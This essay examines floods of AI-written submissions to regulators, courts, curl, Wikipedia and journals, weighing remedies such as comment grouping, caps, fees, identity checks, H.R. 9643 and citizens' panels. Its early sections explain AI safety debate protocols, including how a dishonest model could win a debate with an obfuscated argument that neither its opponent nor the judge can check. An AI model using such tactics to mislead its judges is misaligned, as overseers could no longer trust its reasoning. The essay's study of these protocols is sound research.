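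The advisory group would prefer AI companies not to test advanced problems on private models at all. OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice about how to release results, and that it will fund workshops and conferences to help people understand the major ones. The funding would pay for some of the work its papers create, but money doesn't quickly produce more specialists in a narrow field.

At a Harvard meeting in October, 32 mathematicians recommended using formal proof to supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the libraries. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) acknowledges that many of its proposed changes may temporarily give faculty more work. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, a group of formalisation experts, oppose formalising everything as fast as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), they warn that doing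 it badly would probably cause lasting damage. For example, a wrong definition in a shared library would affect every later theorem that used it.

Nobody has to answer OpenAI's papers the way an agency has to answer comments, and most mathematicians can ignore nearly all of them. But someone who has spent years on one of the 372 problems needs to know whether it is solved. A Lean proof can settle this within days, provided it proves the right statement.

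### Safety research that computers can score

Much AI safety research is about how models behave, for example whether a new training method makes a model less deceptive. This can't be proved from definitions alone, so researchers have to run tests, and other people have to decide whether the tests measure the right thing.

This kind of research suits AI agents when a test gives a clear score. Suppose an agent is trying to make a small model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. It can train the model with one method, run the test, read the score and try another method.

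An agent that can score its methods can try hundreds and discard those that don't improve the score, without a person having to read about them. But some of the methods it keeps may have passed by luck. If an agent tries 200 useless methods and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, about ten will appear to work. Repeating the test with new questions would remove nearly all of them, but would take more computing.

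New questions don't help if the test misses part of the problem. A method could stop a model from telling the lies researchers can detect without stopping the others. A score is therefore useful only for failures people already know how to measure. Often, nobody has a good test for the failures people fear most in advanced systems.

### Choosing between safety proposals

Researchers have to decide which ideas are worth trying before they test them. A computer can't score an untested idea, so researchers can only measure how well an AI model judges safety proposals by comparing its choices with those of experts.

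A small comparison of this kind can't show much. If a model only guesses which proposal is better in each of 100 pairs, it will usually agree with the experts on between 40 and 60 of them, so a score of 60% would be at the edge of what luck could explain.

Agreeing with the experts doesn't guarantee picking the proposal that would work. Reasonable researchers disagree about which project is more promising, and the experts could be wrong.

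A model with weak judgement would not help much with triage. Suppose AI agents write 1,000 proposals, half of them good, and a team has time to read 100. If the team pairs each good proposal with a bad one, lets a model that is right 60% of the time choose from each pair and then reads 100 of the winners, about 60 will be good, compared with about 50 if it picked 100 proposals at random. A person who was right 80% of the time would raise the number to about 80, but would have to read all 1,000 proposals, which the team doesn't have time to do.

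### AI debate before a weaker judge

Some safety researchers hope to get more out of limited human judgement by having AI models criticise each other. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed training two models to win debates in which they argue for opposing answers to a question. The judge could be a person or a weaker model. The proposal assumes that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie, the opposite of Brandolini's law.

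The rules are meant to save the judge from reading the whole argument. Suppose one model argues that a complicated program is safe. It divides its case into ten claims, each of those into ten smaller ones, and each of those into ten again, making 1,000 basic steps. The conclusion depends on all of them, and one is false. At each level, the opponent picks the claim that contains the false step. After three choices, the judge only has to decide whether that one step is true.

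A Gish gallop would fail under these rules, because each added step gives the opponent another place to find a mistake. But in the persuasion experiments, a model that made 37 claims benefited from the overall impression they made, and nobody forced it to defend the weakest one.

### Errors that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest model in a debate can build an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can tell the conclusion is wrong but can't locate the false step. The dishonest model may not be able to locate it either.

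For example, a computer can quickly determine that a 2,000-digit number is not prime, even when finding its factors is practically impossible. A dishonest model could still argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claiming that each range contains none. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest model can't tell which. Here it could show the judge the quick test, but the problem arises for questions where the honest model has no such short answer.

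The honest model can then say only that some step is wrong, although each one looks fine. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks a single step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. A correct argument of the same length would look much the same to the judge. Dishonest models can win if the judge accepts long arguments whenever nobody can find a mistake, but if the judge rejects all long arguments, honest models lose whenever establishing the truth requires one.

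Lean doesn't have this difficulty, because its kernel checks every step and catches an error in line nine million as reliably as one in line three. But most arguments about whether an AI system is safe contain steps that nobody knows how to write in Lean, such as a claim that a test resembles real use.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed different rules, under which the critic doesn't have to find the error:

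1. One model, the prover, divides its main claim into smaller claims.
2. The other model, the estimator, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of those estimates and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The models repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question simple enough for the judge.

In the example with 1,000 steps, the estimator could give each step a 99.5% chance of being true. If the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, its chance of being true is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. The prover can object that the estimate for a particular step is too low, but that estimate is off by at most half a percentage point, so the objection helps very little. The prover therefore loses with its false conclusion, even though neither model has found the false step.

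But the same small reductions would also defeat a correct argument with 1,000 steps. The proposal therefore assumes that true answers have stable arguments, whose conclusions barely change when the estimates shift slightly. Under that assumption, an honest model can win without needing much more computing than its opponent, provided the judge correctly decides the simple questions at the end.

A long mathematical proof is about as unstable as an argument can be, since one false step may ruin it, but mathematicians can check such proofs with Lean. Arguments about AI safety vary in how stable they are. The claim that a model won't deceive its developers might rest on several independent kinds of evidence, so that a small doubt about any one would hardly matter, or on a long chain of reasoning about how the model works. A company with only the long chain couldn't rely on these rules to convince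 the judge, even if its model was safe.

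## What the cases share, where they differ and which remedies work

Mathematicians can use Lean to check a proof, but most other people who receive AI-written arguments have no such tool. The cases also differ in who sends the arguments and whether anyone has to answer them.

| Case | Who produced the text | Proof that AI wrote it? | Duty to answer | Cheapest filter | Did volume change the outcome? |
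|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | Industry contractors, a student, an unknown source | No, scripts and templates were enough | Yes, significant points | Matching copied text | No sign of it |
| Digital asset tax rule, 2023 | Individuals and groups | For some comments | Yes, significant points | Software that finds near-duplicates | No sign of it |
| Smoking and vaping, Britain, 2023 | Unknown | No | No individual replies | Technical traces of bots | No, officials removed the responses |
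| Gas heaters, California, 2025 | A lobbying firm's contractor | No, the contractor denies it | Not to each sender | None, staff had to ask the senders | Unproven |
| German social courts | Claimants | In many cases | Yes, every claim | None, judges read everything | More work, no known rise in success |
| curl | Strangers, later also AI scanners | In many cases | None in law, but ignoring a report is risky | A program that triggers the bug | Rewards ended, real flaws fixed |
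| Wikipedia | Individual editors | Where they left clear signs | None | Invented sources, leftover chatbot phrases | Editors changed their rules |
| ICLR 2026 | Authors and reviewers | From detectors only | None in law, but authors usually reply | Searching for invented references | Unknown |
| AI Action Plan | Mostly individuals | Nobody has measured it | None | One person reading for ten weeks | No sign of it |
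| OpenAI's mathematics | One company | Yes | None | Lean, if the code states the right theorem | Each proof counts separately |

### What makes a flood of arguments hard to handle

The burden is heaviest where readers have a duty to answer, accept free text of any length and can't easily spot a bad argument, and where senders lose nothing by being wrong. Germany's social courts have all of these problems. curl had nearly all of them in 2025, because its team couldn't safely ignore a report and its bounty paid for valid reports without charging for invalid ones.

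Removing one of these conditions can be enough. Wikipedia's editors have no duty to answer, so they can hide an AI-written comment and move on. British officials could easily check for bots in the vaping consultation. The software company whose developers doubled their output paid for both the writing and the reviewing, so it could slow the writing. The tax officials had a legal duty to answer and received thousands of free-text comments, but many made the same points and software could help group them.

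Schmitz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their 84 cases of possible flooding. The services in the more serious cases set few limits on the length or number of submissions, and in some of these cases a successful submission legally required officials to do a lot of work.

The California emails don't fit this pattern, because they were easy to answer. Their harm depended on whether decision-makers counted them as support and whether anyone could check the names.

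Ten cases are too few to establish what predicts harm in general, and most became known because somebody complained, which leaves out offices that coped without trouble. Schmitz and colleagues built their list of risk factors largely from precedent and theory, and nobody has yet tested how well it predicts which services will struggle.

### What governments have done so far

Schmitz and colleagues divide the possible responses into two strategies. A government can suppress demand by adding friction such as fees and caps or by reducing what a successful applicant gains. Or it can increase capacity by hiring staff, redesigning the service or using AI to process requests.

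Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the 84 cases. They added friction in 14 cases (17%), redesigned something in 13 (15%) and introduced AI tools in 21 (25%). Most responses were small or non-binding, such as guidance on using AI, and all the redesigns were minor. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether any of the responses worked. They expect friction to become the usual response because an office can add it during a surge, while a serious redesign can take years.

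The table shows how each remedy would change the time it takes to answer submissions, where *n* is the number of submissions, *d* the number of distinct arguments, *g* the time to sort one submission and *a* the time to answer one argument.

| Remedy | Strategy | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping similar comments | Increase capacity | Staff answer *d* arguments instead of *n* submissions |
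| Caps per person | Suppress demand | Lowers *n* |
| Fees and deposits | Suppress demand | Lower *n* by raising the production cost |
| Identity checks | Either | Lower *n* and make a count of people more reliable |
| Structured forms | Increase capacity | Lower *g* and *a* |
| Disclosure rules | Neither | May lower *g* |
| AI triage | Increase capacity | Lowers *g* and sometimes *a* |
| Citizens' panels | Neither | Make *n* irrelevant as a measure of opinion |

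### Grouping similar comments

Grouping similar comments has the clearest measured effect. Richard Revesz, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Biden, reported that one agency used software to reduce 300,000 comments on a proposed rule to 30,000 distinct ones. If each comment takes a minute to read, that cuts the first reading from 5,000 hours to 500. These 30,000 probably contained far fewer distinct arguments, so grouping them again by meaning could have saved more time.

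Using software to group duplicate letters shuts out almost nobody, because a point still gets an answer if 10,000 people make it in the same words. People who add their own paragraph to a form letter are most at risk, since the software may discard that paragraph with the copies. Senders can get around simple matching by having AI reword every letter, and if they also vary the arguments, even software that compares meaning can't help.

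### Caps, and Japan's energy plan

A cap can stop one person from taking up a large share of readers' time, but it may barely reduce the total, as with the limits at arXiv and NIH. Japan's consultation on its energy plan shows that officials also can't limit each person if they don't know who is writing.

Japan's economy ministry found that 46 people had each sent at least ten comments on the plan, according to *Massive public comment submission with generated AI* (2025), a set of notes on a newspaper report. Together they sent 3,940, an average of 86 each and about a tenth of the total. Most opposed nuclear power. The ministry believed they had used AI to produce many versions of the same point. Limiting them to one comment each would have removed 3,894 comments but left the nine-tenths that other people sent.

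The government's online system in effect encouraged people to comment more than once. According to a guide for campaigners by the climate group Kiko Network (2025), each form was for a single opinion, so anyone with several had to submit several forms. The guide also says people didn't have to give their names.

Schmitz and colleagues report that Japanese authorities responded by blocking submissions from certain internet addresses, but don't say how many comments this stopped. Many people in an office or on a mobile network can share one address, so a block may also shut out people who have sent nothing. And a determined sender can switch addresses, as Max Weiss did in 2019 when a US government website blocked his computer.

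In *Government's alarming revision of the public comment system* (2025), the anti-nuclear group CNIC opposed plans to tighten the rules. It points out that the website limits each comment to 6,000 characters, while the documents under discussion can run to hundreds of pages, so one person may need to send several comments. CNIC also defends AI-written comments, arguing that the AI follows the writer's instructions and so expresses the writer's opinion. That is true when the person reads the text and agrees with it, but 86 versions of the text still express only one person's opinion.

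A ministry could let people send as many comments as they need and count the commenters rather than the comments. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications did this in *意見及びそれに対する総務省の考え方*, its replies to a 2025 consultation. But it had only three commenters to tell apart, and the method fails if thousands write anonymously.

CNIC thinks people compete to submit the most comments because ministries consult the public at the end, when little can still change. Some evidence fits this explanation. e-mc2.gr's *Japan disregarded widespread calls to raise its 2035 emissions goal* reports that about four-fifths of the comments on Japan's emissions target were in favor of a more ambitious one. The number of comments reportedly made the government submit the target to the United Nations a week late, but did not change the target.

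A much smaller consultation had a different result. Ishii and Kameda (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Public Comments on Japan's Environmental Plans*, had ChatGPT compare 382 comments on an environmental plan with the government's replies, and linked 84 of them (22%) to changes in the text. This shows that a ministry can revise a plan at this stage, but the two consultations concerned different decisions, so the contrast doesn't show that ministries consider comments more carefully when they receive fewer.

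### Fees and deposits

Britain tested fees on a large scale before chatbots existed. From July 2013, workers had to pay up to £1,200 to take an employer to an employment tribunal, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The share of claims that succeeded also fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if the fees had mainly put off people with weak cases. The Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they denied people access to justice.

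Fees also favour rich senders. If the FCC had charged 50 cents per comment in 2017, the student who sent 7.7 million comments would have owed almost $3.9 million and would surely have given up. The broadband industry's bill would have roughly doubled, to about $8.5 million, which its members could easily have paid.

A refundable deposit is fairer because only people who are wrong lose money. A $12 deposit would have given the sender of the curl report worth $11 on average a small expected loss. Someone with an even chance of the same $1,100 reward could still expect to gain more than $500. But people must be able to afford the deposit, and it deters only those who know their chances are poor. A claimant who trusts a chatbot more than the court would expect to get the money back.

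Governments can also remove the reward for sending weak claims in bulk. Schmitz and colleagues describe a Dutch reform that stopped middlemen from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations, though owners could still object for themselves. This approach works only where somebody profits from the number of claims, so it wouldn't stop a campaigner who cares about the decision rather than the money.

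### Identity checks

Asking for a name doesn't verify anyone's identity. The Digital Agency asked people for their name, address and contact details in its *意見公募要領* (2024), the instructions for another Japanese consultation. The contractors who faked comments on net neutrality could easily have filled in such a form, because they had 1.4 million stolen names and addresses.

A login through a national digital identity system is harder to fake. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding one to the most exposed services so that a computer can enforce a limit per person. More than 100 jurisdictions already have some digital identity infrastructure, but how well it prevents flooding still needs research.

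One reason for doubt is that South Korea has mandatory digital identity, yet Schmitz and colleagues still list its online civil courts as a case in which submissions became more complex. A login identifies who sent a claim but doesn't confirm that the rulings it cites exist. South Korea introduced a service for verifying case numbers, which addresses that problem directly without shutting anyone out.

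Identity checks can silence people who fear retaliation. CNIC gives the example of a government worker who opposes government policy. It also notes that in 2002 Japan's Defense Agency investigated people who had asked it for information and circulated a list of them internally. An agency could reduce this risk by having a separate body confirm that each commenter is a different real person, without passing on their names. A campaign could still pay people to lend their logins, or mislead them about what they were signing.

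### Forms, disclosure and AI triage

A structured form asks specific questions instead of inviting an open letter, which makes answers quicker to compare. In Britain's vaping consultation, it also helped officials recognise the bots. But making a service easier to use can increase demand. Schmitz and colleagues cite research in which a Boston app for requesting city services increased reports by 33%. Scripts can also tick boxes even more easily than they can write letters, and a form may leave no room for a problem its designers didn't foresee. A short space for free text would help with that, but officials would have a little more to read.

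Disclosure rules look like the weakest remedy. In 2025, curl required reporters to declare any use of AI, and the worthless reports kept coming. A dishonest sender can leave out the declaration, so the rule mostly identifies honest people, including those who used AI only to correct their English. If officials then gave declared AI text less attention, they would be punishing people for being honest.

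Looking for deception would be better than looking for AI. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, Skerry wants technology that identifies fraudulent comments but doesn't want to stop people from using AI to edit comments they write themselves.

AI triage is the response governments have tried most often. Brazil uses AI tools to detect fake medical certificates, and British planning authorities have used AI to analyse the sentiment of comments on local plans. Sentiment is a poor measure because it mainly shows how many people are for or against a plan, and AI readers may already give too much weight to numbers. Sorting comments by argument would be more useful.

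Skerry argues that checking AI's work reliably would probably take longer than having experts do the work themselves. The argument is about the evidence behind a rule, where one missing study could matter a great deal. It is more convincing for using AI to dismiss comments than for using it to group them, because officials can check a sample of the groups and correct them. If AI dismisses comments, the people most likely to lose out are those who make an unusual point badly. A sender with the same model can also keep rewriting a bad argument until it gets through.

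### The 2021 recommendation and H.R. 9643

The Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, took up these questions after the net neutrality docket. On 17 June 2021 it adopted Recommendation 2021-1, *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*, which agencies don't have to follow. According to the Free State Foundation (2021), whose president belongs to the Conference, the recommendation proposes best practices for using technology to handle such comments efficiently and transparently.

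The recommendation and the research report behind it, *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*, rightly distinguish the problem of mass comments, which need to be grouped, from that of falsely attributed comments, which need an identity check.

The campaign group Free Press worried that agencies would confuse real comments with fake ones. It welcomed an attempt in a late draft to distinguish them, but feared the proposal might still "denigrate mass-public comments as disruptive". The fear was reasonable, because an official with a million comments to process has the same practical reason to want fewer of them whether they are real or fake.

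Congress has since considered making some of these practices compulsory. Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced H.R. 9643, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), on 13 July 2026. As introduced, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* would:

- make agencies verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being is submitting each electronic comment;
- make them label mass comments, which it defines as large organised batches of comments that are identical in wording or substance and come from different signatories;
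- let them publish one example of a mass comment with the number received, instead of every copy;
- make them adopt a public policy on computer-generated and mass comments within a year.

The bill would also require GAO to report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are and how to identify them. It would not change how agencies consider mass comments.

James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, then offered a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026). It kept the verification and the labels but no longer let agencies publish only one example. That was an improvement because people can't search for comments sent in their name without their consent if the agency publishes only one copy out of 100,000.

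The bill's main weakness is that it checks whether a human sent the comment, but not whether the person named agreed to it. Higgins said in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) that many of the repeated comments behind the bill came from "false profiles". Someone who types another person's name into a form or pastes in text from a chatbot would still pass the bill's test. Regulations.gov already uses a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to stop bots, but Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that CAPTCHAs no longer stop them reliably. Better verification would still block crude scripts like those used in 2017.

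The definition of a mass comment also misses some floods of comments. It might not cover what the 46 prolific commenters in Japan submitted, because 86 versions of a comment from one person don't come from different signatories.

The committee approved an amended bill on 22 July 2026 by 24 votes to 19. Legis1 records that the vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour. That vote is the latest action in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), so the bill has not become law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. The Lobby's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024) shows that an earlier version passed the House in May 2024 and reached the Senate's calendar that December, but the Senate never voted on it.

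### Citizens' panels

A government that wants to know what the public thinks can choose a small group of citizens at random, give them time to hear evidence from several sides and ask for their recommendations, instead of relying on whoever writes in. A campaign can't gain seats in the group, however many letters it sends.

Ireland used this method for its abortion law. From November 2016 to April 2017, a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen members, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends discussing it. The public sent more than 12,000 written submissions, but the members decided by vote. They recommended much wider access to abortion, and in May 2018 about two-thirds of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. The referendum suggests that the assembly's view was close to public opinion, but it can't show how much the assembly influenced the result.

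A panel of about 100 people is a rough measure of opinion, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if everyone invited takes part. In practice many decline, particularly people who work at weekends or care for children, though pay and childcare can help. A panel also can't replace an agency's legal duty to answer comments. The agency needs to hear from an engineer who knows that a proposed limit on a power plant's emissions is unworkable, and a panel of that size is unlikely to include one.

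Campaigners can still try to influence which experts a panel hears and what its briefing papers say. The random selection of members can also fail. In early 2018 the company that recruited the Irish assembly's members discovered that a recruiter had filled seven places through personal contacts, though those seven had joined after the votes on abortion.
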